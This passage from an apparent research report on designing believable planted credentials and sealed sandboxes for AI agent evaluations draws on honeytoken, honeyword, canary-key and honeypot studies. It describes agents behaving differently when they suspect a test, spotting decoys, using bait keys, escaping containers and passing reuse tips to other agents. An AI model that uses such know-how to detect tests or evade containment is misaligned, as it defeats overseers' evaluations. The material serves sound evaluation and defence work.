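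Siren's O'Rahilly has mentioned experiments in which Claude behaved more responsibly when it thought a scenario was real. The belief that nothing was real also played a part in some of Anthropic's accidental attacks.

Placeholder credentials and convincing planted ones may affect agents in opposite ways, though nobody seems to have tested this. An agent that finds a placeholder where a working key should be may infer that the environment is fake and act more freely. It may become more cautious if it finds a perfect token in a convenient place, because that suggests somebody is watching who takes it. If both are in the same container, the effects could cancel out in the average while still changing a large share of individual runs.

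### An experiment on the credentials alone

No published study appears to have varied only the credentials. Kissane and colleagues changed prompts, tools and code together, Ahlqvist and colleagues changed whole scenarios, and the studies of framing changed what the model was told. An experiment that varied only the credentials would be fairly simple to build, apart from one difficulty.

Evaluators can test whether a fake-looking cloud key changes what an agent does with a convincing admin token. The admin token is the bait and should stay identical in every run, while the cloud key, which is only part of the background, should change. The placeholder can't go in the admin token itself, because an agent that ignores a token reading `your-token-here` may only have noticed that it wouldn't work.

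The cloud key can vary in text and in placement, which gives four arms:

| Text of the cloud key | Ordinary place: `~/.aws/credentials` | Convenient place: `refund_logs_key.txt` in the project folder |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | Could be a template nobody filled in | Looks like a clumsy prop |
| Well-formed | Nothing unusual | Looks like a trap |

In the convenient arms, the file is named as if it gives access to production logs that the agent would like to have, and no program reads it. In all four arms, the admin token is in the settings of the colleague's nightly refund script, with a comment that she must approve every run.

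Every session should start from the same recorded opening, in which the agent has already displayed both files. Otherwise agents would find the convenient key more often, and the results would mix the effect of finding it with the effect of reacting to it. A well-formed key creates another difference, because an agent may try it and get a strange response, while it has no reason to try a placeholder. Telling the agents in every arm not to contact Amazon from this server would mostly prevent this. The instruction might make all the agents a little more careful, but it couldn't explain a difference between arms.

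The main outcome is whether the agent uses the admin token. Evaluators should also check its reasoning for suspicion and, after the session, ask a copy of the agent what it thought the session was for. If average token use did not change, the answers would show whether some agents had become careful while others had become reckless.

To choose the number of runs, let p₁ and p₂ be the rates of token use in two arms. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, each arm needs about

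n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 provides the 80% chance of detection. For a fall from 20% to 10%,

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.09) / 0.01 = 196

or about 200 runs per arm and 800 altogether. They should cover many versions of the payments company, with every version in all four arms, since 200 runs of a single scenario would reveal little about any other.

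That many runs is feasible, but the estimate assumes a large effect. If only 30% of agents notice the placeholder and the rate falls from 20% to 17%, as in the example at the start, the same formula gives about 2,600 runs per arm. If agents rarely use the token, as in Lim and Neo's sessions, detecting a fall from 4% to 2% takes about 1,100 runs per arm. Showing that the text matters more in one place than in the other also takes many runs, about 450 per arm if the rate is 20% in three arms and 10% in the fourth.

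A sensible first step would be a small pilot that only measures how often agents notice the cloud key. If hardly any do, there is little point in running the rest of the study.

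## What makes a decoy credential believable

Evaluators who don't want agents to recognise a planted credential have much the same problem as companies that plant false credentials for thieves to find, and the companies have worked on it for longer. Computer security has exact definitions of a convincing decoy, several ways to generate one, and some recent tests of whether decoys fool AI agents.

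### From bogus towns to honeytokens

A honeypot is a decoy computer system with no legitimate users, so anyone who connects to it is probably an intruder. A honeytoken applies the same idea to a single piece of data. In *HoneyTokens*, a post to a honeypot mailing list, Spitzner (2003) described honeytokens as documents, spreadsheets or web pages that nobody should be touching. The post forwarded a message from Augusto Paes de Barros, whom an article published by Symantec credits with coining the word that year.

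The practice is older than the term for it. The Symantec article mentions map-makers who put bogus towns on their maps to find out whether competitors were selling copies, and Cliff Stoll, who planted files to track a German hacker. Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues (2009), in *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents*, add that Stoll's files were made to look like classified documents and had alarms attached. The bogus town works only if the copier overlooks it, while Stoll's files had to attract attention. A good decoy can need to be inconspicuous or enticing, and the two qualities don't always go together.

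### A test of indistinguishability

Bowen and colleagues define believability by means of an experiment:

1. Take the decoy and a genuine document chosen at random.
2. Give both to an adversary, who tries to pick the genuine one using only information in the two documents.
3. Record a 1 if the adversary picks the genuine document and a 0 otherwise.

A perfect decoy is one for which

Pr[result = 1] = 1/2

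so that the adversary does no better than by tossing a coin. To show that a decoy isn't perfect, it is enough to find one method that picks the genuine document more than half the time. For a made-up GitHub token with random final characters, the checksum is such a method, and it is almost never wrong.

The realism win rate comes from the same experiment, with transcripts instead of documents, but it counts the judge's mistakes. A win rate far above 50% would be as bad as one far below it. If a judge picked the test as the more realistic transcript 80% of the time, anyone who knew this could reverse its answers and correctly identify the test 80% of the time.

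This definition covers only the information in the two documents, not where the decoy is placed. A well-formed admin token in a file called `refund_admin_token.txt` could be a perfect decoy by this definition and still look planted. Bowen and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing four levels of adversary. The least capable relies on a first glance, and the next checks facts elsewhere, such as whether a person named in the document exists. A highly capable adversary has the best tools and inside information about the organisation. The most dangerous may also know that the system contains decoys and try to disable or avoid them.

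Bowen and colleagues compare the last case to encryption, where knowing the method doesn't help an attacker who lacks the key. Likewise, knowing that decoys exist should not help anyone identify them, but how to achieve this was an open problem at the time. An agent with a shell can do most of what the second adversary does, and a model that has learned from training how evaluators build tests may be closer to the fourth.

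Variability is a related property that applies to the whole set of decoys. A generator is perfectly variable if an adversary who has seen all N earlier decoys, and knows they are fake, still has only a 1/2 chance of telling the next one from a real credential. Decoys that share a sentence fail this test, because one search finds them all, even if there are 100. Evaluators who fill every container from one script run the same risk. An agent usually sees only one container, but a model trained in environments built by that script could have learned to recognize patterns in its output.

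### Hiding one password among twenty

The best-defined decoys are honeywords, which Juels and Rivest proposed in *Honeywords* (2013) to detect stolen passwords. Websites normally store a hash of each password, a scrambled version that is hard to reverse, but a thief who steals the file of hashes can still recover many passwords by guessing. The proposed file holds hashes of several passwords for each user, one real and the rest honeywords. A separate server, the honeychecker, records which one is real and raises an alarm if anyone tries to log in with a honeyword.

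Suppose each account has one real password and k − 1 honeywords. If the honeywords are perfect, a thief has a 1/k chance of picking the real password, and researchers call such a set perfectly flat. With k = 2, that chance is 1/2, the same as for the perfect decoy. With k = 20, the thief gets in 5% of the time and sets off the alarm the other 95%. A thief who needs three accounts then has a (1/20)³ chance, or 1 in 8,000, of choosing correctly every time.

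In practice, attackers can pick a real password out from its decoys more often than by chance because people choose passwords in predictable ways. In *Act as a Honeytoken Generator!*, Reti, Becker and colleagues (2024) tried to make better decoys with language models. They took 1,000 users from a leaked database and gave GPT-3.5 each user's name, username, email address and date of birth. The model generated 20 passwords for each user, and the researchers kept 19 and mixed in the real one. They then used an existing attack program, trained on other leaked passwords, to try to find the real password.

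By Reti and colleagues' measure, the attack picked the real password from among GPT-3.5's honeywords about 15% of the time, compared with 29% for honeywords made with the methods of Juels and Rivest. If those rates held independently for each account, a thief who needed the passwords to three accounts would succeed about once in 290 attempts against GPT-3.5's honeywords and once in 40 against the older ones. In a simulation that allowed 500 failed logins in total, the attack recovered about 140 of the 1,000 real passwords when the honeywords came from the better prompts. Reti and colleagues estimate that blind guessing would have recovered about 27. They describe the result as close to perfect, but that is generous because the attack did about five times as well as chance. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and current ones may produce more convincing honeywords.

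In *Some Remarks on Honeyword Based Password-Cracking Detection*, Erguler (2014) suggested using other users' real passwords as the honeywords, and called the resulting sets perfectly flat. Real passwords have the right statistics, but they can still look wrong on someone else's account. For example, a password made from Maria's name and year of birth would look wrong on Tom's account to a thief who had both users' details. *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* (2025) reports that no major authentication platform has adopted honeywords after more than a decade of research, and lists flatness among the unsolved problems.

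Even so, honeywords are an easy kind of decoy to make believable. All 20 passwords sit in the same file under the same username, so their placement doesn't reveal which one is real. The admin token at the payments company is harder to make believable, because the container has no real token like it and an agent can compare it with everything around it.

### Believable, enticing and conspicuous

Bowen and colleagues define two other properties that people easily confuse with believability. A decoy is enticing if the adversary chooses it as often as the documents the adversary wants. It is conspicuous if the adversary is likely to come across it, which depends on how many steps lead there and how likely each one is. For example, if agents list the colleague's folder in 30% of sessions and open her command history in half of those, they see the admin token in 15% of sessions, however genuine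 it looks.

A decoy can be so enticing that it is no longer believable. Reti and colleagues also had models write robots.txt files, in which websites tell search engines which pages to skip, with a few paths that might tempt an intruder. Security researchers then rated the files. Reti and colleagues note that an online pet-food shop would arouse suspicion if its file mentioned nuclear power codes, and they found similar anomalies in the files that ChatGPT wrote.

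For a company, how enticing a decoy is may matter more than how believable it is. Bowen and colleagues note that an intruder may have to open a decoy to judge whether it is real, and opening it can be enough to set off the alarm. In their trial, they filled three invented users' home directories with genuine personal data, changed the names, and added decoys with names like "stolen passwords" and "credit card". They then posted login details for the machines on web forums, as if a novice had leaked them by accident.

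Twenty people logged in during the first week. Almost all of them opened the decoys among their first files, and many also looked at the command history. Five set off an alarm, for example by trying the password of a decoy Gmail account, which shows that some people will use a password even from a file with a very suspicious name. The trial can't show what share of thieves the decoys would catch, because some of the others were probably just curious and would never have used a stranger's password.

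In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) handle the two properties separately when they build traps for AI attackers. They make a trap realistic by basing it on a real, working service, and tempting by offering a reward, such as a deployment key and a database login. Evaluators could do the same with the admin token. It is tempting because it controls refunds, and a working refund system behind it would make it believable.

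A believable decoy can also fool a company's own staff, wasting their time or triggering alarms. Bowen and colleagues therefore require that a legitimate user can always tell a decoy from a real document. In the notation of the experiment, the probability of choosing correctly between the two should be 1 for the owner and 1/2 for the thief. In an evaluation, the agent is both the authorised programmer and the possible thief, so no token can be obvious to it in one role and undetectable in the other. Evaluators have to show the agent what it may use through instructions and visible limits, because they can't make the bait look fake.

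### PHANTOM: fitting the decoy to its organisation

The generator *PHANTOM* tries to make decoys believable by filling them with details of the organisation that plants them. It starts from a profile of the company's domain, short name, services, database and teams, and has a separate routine for each of eight types of credential. For an imaginary payments firm at payflow.io, the AWS routine writes a key ID, a cloud region, a section label with the company's name, and a comment naming the account that supposedly owns the key. The account name combines the names of the company and one of its services, as in `payflow_payments_api_deploy`, whereas a template might just use "admin". A settings file gets database addresses on the company's domain and variables that begin with the company's name.

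*PHANTOM* then scores each decoy c with

B(c) = 0.20 S_v + 0.30 S_c + 0.20 S_n + 0.30 S_h

where the four parts are syntax, coherence with the organisation, statistical normality and human acceptance, each between 0 and 1. The experiment compared its decoys with others made from fixed templates:

| Part of the score | Weight | What the scorer looks for | Templates | *PHANTOM* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
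| Syntax | 0.20 | The right format for the type of credential | 0.842 | 0.876 |
| Coherence | 0.30 | The organisation's own names, and no stock strings such as `example.com` | 0.396 | 0.705 |
| Statistics | 0.20 | A natural mix of random and readable values | 0.638 | 0.740 |
| Human acceptance | 0.30 | A formula based mainly on coherence | 0.062 | 1.000 |
| Total | | | 0.576 | 0.778 |

Coherence accounts for most of the 0.20 gap between the totals. It contributes about 0.09 directly (0.30 × 0.309) and roughly another 0.05 through the formula for human acceptance, where it has a weight of 0.55.

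The evidence behind these numbers is limited. Each method had only 32 decoys, one for each combination of eight types and four invented organisations. No people judged the decoys, although the abstract mentions human evaluators.

The totals also don't follow from the parts. Applying the weights to the table gives 0.433 for the templates and 0.835 for *PHANTOM*. This is probably because the human-acceptance row shows the share of decoys whose total reached 0.65, which the experiment counted as fooling a human reviewer. That was 2 of 32 for the templates and 32 of 32 for *PHANTOM*. Working backwards from the totals, the human-acceptance values used in the formula must have averaged about 0.54 and 0.81. The rise in acceptance from 6.2% to 100% is therefore based on the total score and isn't a separate measurement.

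The bigger problem is that the scorer rewards what the generator inserts. *PHANTOM* adds the organisation's names and avoids stock strings, and the scorer adds marks for the names and deducts them for the strings. One of the three simulated scanners that the decoys had to evade works the same way. A high score therefore shows that the generator works as designed, but is weak evidence that a thief would believe the decoys.

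The AWS keys show how much such a scorer can miss. *PHANTOM* writes `AKIA` followed by 17 characters, 21 in all, while Amazon's key IDs have 20. Its syntax check requires the same 17 characters, so it accepts the faulty keys and would reject a genuine one. *PHANTOM* also reported its largest improvement over the templates on AWS keys. Two of the four organisation profiles mistakenly combine Microsoft's or Google's cloud with the name of an Amazon region. An agent that knows cloud services could notice either mistake immediately.

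It is still plausible that context matters, since real prompts, tools and code made Kissane and colleagues' audits look more realistic. But an agent can also check every added detail. If a comment labels the cloud key as belonging to the company's ledger service, but the code contains no such service, the decoy would be more believable without the comment. A scorer that sees only the credential can't detect this mismatch, so evaluators need to compare the finished decoy with the rest of the container.

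### Where an agent will take the bait

*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) also tested decoys directly on AI agents, using a small imitation of a records service whose debugging page leaked a real key to its data. In the first study, a model with 9.7 billion parameters had to get the records. One version of the service also contained an old internal service with no legitimate use and a backup file with a canary credential. In another version, the internal service returned endless false leads.

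The model ignored all of these decoys because it found what it needed early and had no reason to look at anything else. It read the leaked key and exported the records in six requests each time. With only one session per version, this evidence is anecdotal.

Ghifiardi then put the decoy where the leak had been. In the second study, a model with 4 billion parameters went through 20 sessions in each of three conditions:

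| Debugging page | Sessions in which the agent got the records | Sessions in which it used the canary key |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | No canary key present |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | No canary key present |
| Shows a canary key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Only closing the leak protected the records. The decoy helped with detection, identifying the attacker in 19 sessions. In the remaining session, the agent read the page but tried a key that the service didn't recognise.

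The figure of 19 in 20 is weaker evidence of believability than it looks. The instructions told the agent about the debugging page and the address for exporting records, so it didn't have to search for them. It also had no other key, so it had nothing to lose by trying this one even if it suspected a decoy. Using a credential doesn't prove that the agent believed it was real. Both models were very small by current standards, and larger ones might be more careful or more suspicious.

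A further study is closer to the case of the payments company. Several attacking agents shared the service with one legitimate agent, whose instructions included a valid key. In one run, the legitimate agent, again the 4-billion-parameter model, opened the debugging page and used the key it found there instead of its own. In another run, with the larger model, the legitimate agent saw the bait and left it alone. Ghifiardi concludes that companies' usual assumption that only an intruder would touch a decoy is unsafe when some of the legitimate users are language models. For evaluators, this means an agent may use bait without bad intent, and even when it doesn't need it.

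### How well agents recognise a honeypot

There is more research on whether agents recognise whole decoy services than on whether they recognise single decoy credentials. In *Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026), language models imitated 16 web applications, including a shopping cart and a login service, by making up the response to every request. Hacking agents tried to break in and were told that they might be facing a honeypot and could report it and leave.

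On average, the agents recognised the model-run honeypots only 24% of the time, far less often than simpler ones that answered by fixed rules. The rate varied widely. Claude Code flagged honeypots run by Gemini 3 Flash in 4% of sessions, while Google's Gemini CLI flagged those run by the small model Qwen 3.5 9B in 60%. But Gemini CLI also often flagged real applications, so its flags were weak evidence of a honeypot.

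The agents most often cited answers that contradicted the application's specification or its earlier responses. They also repeatedly cited slow responses, and even the fastest of the five models in the main experiments took more than three seconds to reply. More ambitious deception backfired. When the researchers told the honeypots to persuade agents that the application was secure, the agents stayed longer but recognised the honeypot 45% of the time. When the honeypots tried to slip instructions to the agents, the rate was 50%. The same inconsistencies and delays are likely to cause trouble in evaluations where a language model simulates the server.

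Recognition also depends on what the agent knows about honeypots. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) built an attack program in which a language model chooses from a fixed set of probes and then decides whether each service is real. They ran three open models on 11 network layouts, 12 times each. The decoys were well-known honeypot programs that imitate a login server and industrial equipment. Half the runs used an ordinary prompt, and the other half used one that also pointed out known signs of these honeypots in the probe results and gave a rule for classifying them.

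With the ordinary prompt, the models recognised 189 of 1,008 honeypots, or 19%. With the clues, they recognised 979, or 97%. The telltale signs appeared in the probe results almost every time under both prompts, so with the ordinary prompt the models usually saw the evidence but didn't recognise the honeypot. Cordeiro and colleagues attribute these failures to framing rather than a lack of evidence. But the prompt with the clues contained a rule as well as a warning, so it may be more accurate to say that the models lacked knowledge that the researchers then supplied.

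The models needed fewer clues to recognise decoys of familiar technology. Without any, they recognised 98 of 144 decoy login servers, but almost none of the imitation industrial controllers. One model noticed that the login server accepted several generic usernames, including the nonsensical "nosuchuser_x". Evaluators can easily make the same mistake by building an imitation database that accepts any password. Some of the models' reasoning was poor even when the verdict was correct. In a comparison run with another attack program, a model cited a "future" date of 16 July 2026, which was probably the day of the experiment. Mythos 5 had similarly treated the correct year as a sign of simulation.

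Dividing the rate of correct recognition by the rate of false alarms gives the likelihood ratio of an agent's verdict:

| Agent and target | Honeypots it called honeypots | Real services it called honeypots | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, web applications | 33% | 26% | 1.3 |
| *Rouxii*, ordinary prompt, login servers | 68% | 4.9% | 14 |
| *Rouxii*, prompt with clues, login servers | 98% | 0.7% | about 140 |

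The last ratio is based on a single false alarm in 142 decisions, so the true value could easily be half or double that. The researchers had no real industrial equipment to test, so they could not calculate the same ratio for the industrial decoys.

The clues worked so well partly because they described particular programs whose flaws other researchers had already published. A container that evaluators built last week has no published list of flaws. But a popular public test suite stays the same for years, and models could learn its quirks from descriptions in their training data.

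### What carries over to an evaluation

The pairwise experiment can be applied to planted credentials almost unchanged, and it takes little work. Before running a test, evaluators could show a model two folders, one from a real project and one containing the planted credential, and ask which is real. If the model is right 60% of the time, about 200 different pairs give evaluators an 80% chance of detecting that it does better than guessing. Both folders should include the surrounding files, since otherwise evaluators would miss a token that looks planted only because of where it was placed.

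An intruder's doubts differ from a tested agent's. Someone who breaks into a real payments company knows that the company exists and that some of its keys must work. Suppose the intruder finds 20 keys, knows that two are decoys, and recognises one of them. Each of the other 19 then has a 1 in 19 chance (about 5%) of being the second decoy, so the intruder discards the recognised decoy and carries on with the rest.

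An agent in a test can't assume that the company it appears to work for is real, so one badly made credential can make the others less believable. The badly made GitHub token raised the probability of a test from 10% to 69%. Nearly every credential in a test container is planted, so each of the other keys is now about 69% likely to be planted too, even an admin token with no faults.

The container as a whole is therefore more like a honeypot than a real company with honeytokens in it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of honeypots and language models, lists default folder layouts, default user accounts and a lack of lived-in content such as applications and files among the things that expose honeypots to visitors. A company that plants a decoy key on a working server already has that content. Evaluators have to build it or borrow it, as Bowen and colleagues did with real people's files.

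Companies can also benefit from an intruder's doubt. Cordeiro and colleagues describe an earlier study of 130 professional hackers, in which those who had merely heard there might be decoys made less progress, even when they couldn't reliably identify any. A company could gain by announcing decoys it never planted. The same announcement would spoil most tests of how an agent behaves when it thinks its actions are real.

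An unused decoy is a bigger problem in an evaluation than on a company's network. A company loses almost nothing if no one touches its canary credential, and the decoy is still useful if half of all intruders see through it, as long as the other half set off the alarm. Evaluators, however, need to know whether an agent that left the admin token alone was showing restraint or didn't believe the token was real.

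## Credentials that work when tried but open nothing

An agent that doubts a credential can try it, and a realistic format and location won't hide that it doesn't work. Evaluators therefore want planted credentials that pass the checks an agent would naturally make but give it no power over anything important. Companies already plant such credentials, often Amazon cloud keys, but an agent in a sealed container can't connect to Amazon to try them.

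### Valid, authorised and harmful

When people say that a credential "works", they may mean any of these:

- It is valid, meaning that its issuer recognises it.
- It is authorised, meaning that the issuer lets its holder perform some action.
- It is harmful, meaning that the action would damage something real.

An invented cloud key isn't valid, even if it is well formed. The database password at the payments company is valid and authorised to read the customer table, but it is harmless because the evaluators invented the customers. A live admin token at a real payments company would be valid, authorised and harmful.

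A credential can normally do harm only if a system accepts it as valid and then authorises a request made with it. Whoever plants one can make it safe by refusing every request or by allowing only actions that have no consequences. A company that plants a decoy among its real systems has to refuse every request, but evaluators can often allow the action because nothing in the container is worth protecting.

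### How an AWS canary credential works

The software company Atlassian built a system called SPACECRAB to make canary keys in bulk. As Bourke and Grzelak explain in *Breach Detection at Scale with AWS Honey Tokens*, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The defender creates an identity in an AWS account (a named user) and gives it a policy that denies every action on every resource.
2. AWS issues an ordinary access key for that identity. The key's text can't show that it is fake, because AWS really issued it.
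3. The defender records where the key will go and who is responsible for it, and leaves it there.
4. An intruder finds the key and asks AWS whose it is, using a request called GetCallerIdentity. AWS replies with the account number, the identity's full name and an internal ID.
5. AWS writes the request to CloudTrail, its activity log. A program finds the key on the defender's list and sends an alert with the intruder's network address, software and attempted action.
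6. The intruder tries something more useful, such as listing stored files. AWS refuses, and logs that too.

An AWS key with no permissions can still pass the identity check, which is the most natural test of whether a key works. According to AWS's *GetCallerIdentity*, the check requires no permissions and succeeds even if an administrator has explicitly denied it, because AWS returns the same information when it refuses a request.

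AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* says that AWS refuses anything that no policy allows. The deny-everything policy is an explicit denial, which also overrides any permission granted elsewhere. Tracebit, which sells canary credentials, recommends an explicit denial for this reason. Without one, the identity could gain access if a colleague attached a permissive policy by mistake, or if a storage folder had its own access rules that let it in.

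The defender also chooses how long the key lasts. A long-term key works until somebody deactivates it, and one account can have 10,000 of them active (5,000 users with two keys each). A temporary key expires within 36 hours, and an account can have effectively unlimited numbers of them because AWS doesn't store them. If a temporary key triggers an alert, the defender knows it was stolen within the last 36 hours, whereas a two-year-old long-term key could have been stolen at any time in those two years.

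### The intrusion at Grafana Labs

In April 2025, an attacker used a vulnerable automated workflow on GitHub to steal secrets from Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) reports that the company discovered the theft through AWS canary keys its security staff had planted among the secrets that GitHub stores for its projects. Some keys were available to every project and others to only one.

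The attacker ran TruffleHog on the stolen secrets to see which worked. When TruffleHog sent AWS an identity check for the canary keys, Thinkst, which had supplied them, alerted Grafana Labs' staff through Slack. The location of the keys showed the staff where the attacker had got in. Grafana Labs says it contained the intrusion within minutes, and its investigation found no changes to its code and no access to production systems or customer data. The attacker deleted the copied project and the workflow runs to hide the attack, so the company would have taken longer to notice without the canaries.

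A thief has good reason to check a key before using it, but at Grafana Labs the check set off an alarm, which was enough to show that somebody had stolen the secrets. Evaluators learn much less from such a check, because an agent may check a key for an innocent reason. They need to see what the agent does after it learns whether the key works.

Someone may have found a canary credential even if nobody has tried it. Bourke and Grzelak published new keys on two websites every half hour for about a week. On a code-hosting site, strangers tried 82% of the keys, always about 30 minutes after publication, which suggests automated collection. On a text-sharing site, they tried only 9% within the week, after delays of 12 to about 48 hours, even though visitors had viewed the pages within minutes.

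### How an intruder can recognise one

Thinkst's *A “Safety Net” for AWS Canarytokens* (2022) argues that an intruder's ability to recognise a canary matters only if they can do so without triggering it. That has since become easier because a key ID reveals the account that issued it. In *TruffleHog Now Detects AWS Canaries without setting them off* (2024), Ayrey sampled about 500 keys from Thinkst's free service and found that they came from only about half a dozen accounts. TruffleHog can now recognise such keys without contacting AWS. Ayrey says this doesn't affect Thinkst's paid and self-hosted versions. Grafana Labs used the paid version and points out that TruffleHog would have recognised the free keys without setting them off.

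The name of the identity behind a key can also reveal the vendor. The names behind Thinkst's free keys contained the address of its canary website, according to Ayrey. A company can tolerate this, because an intruder has to make the identity check to read the name, and the check triggers the alert. In an evaluation, the name would undermine the results of everything the agent did after reading it.

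The remaining weakness is that a few AWS services don't record requests in CloudTrail. If such a service also reveals something about the key in its error messages, an intruder can identify a canary without being detected. In 2022, Thinkst knew of no service that still did both, although some would confirm that a key was valid without logging the request. Thinkst added a backup that uses AWS's separate record of when each long-term key was last used. This backup can be up to four hours late, and it shows the service but not the action or the intruder's address. Tracebit considers the record very hard to evade, but no equivalent exists for temporary keys.

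Tracebit suggests issuing canaries from one of the organisation's own accounts, so that the account number fits in with the others an intruder might see. Zeltser's *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* recommends self-hosting for high-stakes uses, or at least surrounding the key with realistic content. An otherwise convincing key can still look odd if it is the wrong type. Tracebit's example is one permanent key among many temporary ones on an engineer's laptop.

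### Why this fails in a sealed container

In a sealed container, the identity check never reaches Amazon, so the agent can't confirm that the key is valid and Amazon can't log the attempt. A real canary key therefore behaves the same as a random dummy.

Evaluators lose little without the log, because they already record the agent's commands and usually see an attempt sooner than Amazon's log would show it. Zeltser says alerts for Thinkst's AWS keys can take 2 to 30 minutes, and an agent that runs a command every ten seconds can run 180 in half an hour. The missing answer is a bigger problem, because it leaves the agent with a reason for doubt that the evaluators can't easily remove.

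How easily evaluators can supply a response when the agent tries a credential depends on who issues it. The payments company sets its own database passwords and issues its own admin tokens, so evaluators can run the issuing system inside the container. They can't run Amazon's systems there, and the agent may know a lot about how Amazon's services behave. So if possible, the bait should be a credential the fictional company would issue.

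### Four designs

| Design | What the agent sees | What the evaluators can log | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local imitation of an outside service | Roughly the right answers, from a program in the container | Every request to the imitation | Wrong details, such as an account number that is all zeros |
| Self-hosted real service with synthetic data | The service's genuine behaviour and error messages | Logins, queries and changes | Leftover default logins, data that is too tidy, real security flaws |
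| Narrow route to a dedicated empty account | The outside provider's own answers | The provider's log, possibly late, and traffic through the proxy | The agent uses the route to reach something else |
| Inner sandbox within an outer one | Whatever services the inner sandbox contains | Activity in both layers, including escapes from the inner one | Flaws in the outer layer, or traces of it that reveal the test |

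LocalStack, a program that imitates AWS, handles credentials differently from the real service in ways an agent could notice. According to LocalStack's *Credentials*, it rejects keys with Amazon's usual prefixes unless the user changes a setting, and falls back to account 000000000000. This guards against using real keys by mistake. LocalStack also ignores the secret half of the key, so an agent could change a character in the secret and still be accepted.

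LocalStack would look less suspicious if the evaluators didn't present it as Amazon. Developers use it for ordinary testing, so the payments company's notes could say that its code runs against LocalStack on this server. The credentials file could then contain `test` as both the ID and the secret, which LocalStack accepts. The values look like placeholders, but they work and have a good reason to be there. But LocalStack's software has required authentication since March 2026, according to LocalStack's *Multi-Account Setups*, so evaluators need to check that it will start without a network and without exposing another credential.

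The imitation records service that Ghifiardi built logged any use of the canary key and blocked the client responsible for 15 minutes. In one trial with several attacking agents, three used the key and lost access 39 to 59 seconds after receiving it. The service then refused their next 58 requests. Companies would want this response, but evaluators should leave it out if they want to know what an agent does with a stolen key.

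A self-hosted real service avoids most imitation errors because the software is genuine. A PostgreSQL database in a container rejects a wrong password just as one at a bank does. Evaluators still have to invent the data, but they can set the login's permissions and see every query.

A narrow network route could let the agent's identity check reach a real but empty AWS account. But Amazon's customers share the same services, so if the route also allowed file storage, an agent with somebody else's key could use it to send data out. A proxy that filters only by destination can't detect the action in an encrypted request, and one that decrypts the traffic has to present its own certificate, which the agent may inspect. Anthropic advises evaluators to permit only one outside connection by default, to the model, and confirming a single cloud key is rarely a good enough reason to add another.

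Nested sandboxes protect everyone else if the inner container fails. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, put each test container inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. They hid a secret in the virtual machine and asked the model to escape from the container and read it. A model that escaped was still cut off from the evaluators' computer. Siren also used nested sandboxes.

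The extra layer is worth having. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts at tasks of medium difficulty, and the later Claude Mythos Preview solved so much of the benchmark that the benchmark no longer measures the limit of such models' ability. These containers had deliberate weaknesses, so a well-configured one should hold up better. But during development, models found four routes that Marchand and colleagues hadn't intended, two of which used default login credentials left in the virtual machine. Nesting alone doesn't seal a container, since the agents in this benchmark could reach the internet, so it is best used around one of the other designs.

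### The payments company's three credentials

Self-hosted services with synthetic data are probably the best choice for the payments company. The evaluators run the database and the refund system inside a virtual machine with no internet access, and keep the agent's software and model key outside it.

| Credential | What happens when the agent tries it | Why it is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Database password | Opens the refund service's tables | The customers and payments are invented |
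| Admin token | Shows the colleague's name and role, and allows refunds | The refunds change only an invented ledger |
| Cloud key | Gets no answer, because the network blocks the request | The key has no permissions, even outside the container |

The database needs a random password and must reject all others. Its account should have access only to the tables that the refund service uses, and the evaluators should remove any default administrator login.

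The admin token needs a small working refund system, which should include a page that shows whose token it is, as Amazon's identity check does. The token and the comment limiting its use stay in the colleague's nightly script. The system records any refund the agent issues as "pending". Real refunds often take days, so the test doesn't have to simulate a bank's reply.

A working token also gives the evaluators more to measure. The agent can check whose token it is, read the list of refunds or issue a refund, and each act is more serious than the one before. If the token had no permissions, the agent might stop at the first refusal, and the evaluators wouldn't learn how far it would have gone.

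The cloud key can be a real AWS canary credential from an account that the evaluators use for nothing else. An abandoned backup script explains why the key is on the server, and its AWS identity has an ordinary name that fits the company. The agent can't check the key because outgoing traffic is blocked, which the evaluators can truthfully state in the server's notes. Blocking this traffic is normal at well-secured companies, and Anthropic's computing clusters do it by default.

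If the boundary fails, the agent's first attempt to check the key will reach Amazon and alert the evaluators to the leak. The alert may arrive too late to stop the run, so they still need live monitoring. They also shouldn't scan the finished container with a tool that tries the keys it finds, since that would trigger the alert.

### Safety rules

Harmless credentials can still cause trouble if they leave the test or lead an agent to a real system. Evaluators can reduce that risk with the following rules:

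- Use fresh values in every run. In the tests behind AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one agent left public messages that told other agents how to reuse its accounts and files, and later agents did so. If every run had the same admin token, an agent could get it from such a message without opening the colleague's files. Different values also show which run a stray token came from.
- Don't share names with real firms. Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported attacks on real websites whose names matched a fictional target's. Evaluators can register the fictional company's domain themselves and leave it empty. For machines inside the company, they can use names ending in `.internal`, which is reserved for private networks and doesn't look like documentation in the way `.example` does.
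- Don't reuse credentials or their surroundings after publication. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) describes agents that began to suspect a test of web research after about 30 million tokens and searched online for the benchmark's specification. New passwords alone won't hide a familiar scenario. Marchand and colleagues keep some of their tasks private.
- Make credentials expire automatically. A copy may survive in a log or a published transcript long after the evaluators have deleted the container. The expiry time should be later than the end of the longest run, or the agent may find that the token has stopped working halfway through.
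- Test the network boundary before each evaluation. Reading the settings isn't enough, because the evaluators may have misunderstood them.

Anthropic recommends that the tested model first examine the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access, stopping to report if it succeeds. This matters even in a small project like Ghifiardi's lab. Its services passed 60 isolation and enforcement checks, but a separate monitoring program had a flaw that could expose other internal machines, and its network settings didn't reliably block outgoing traffic.

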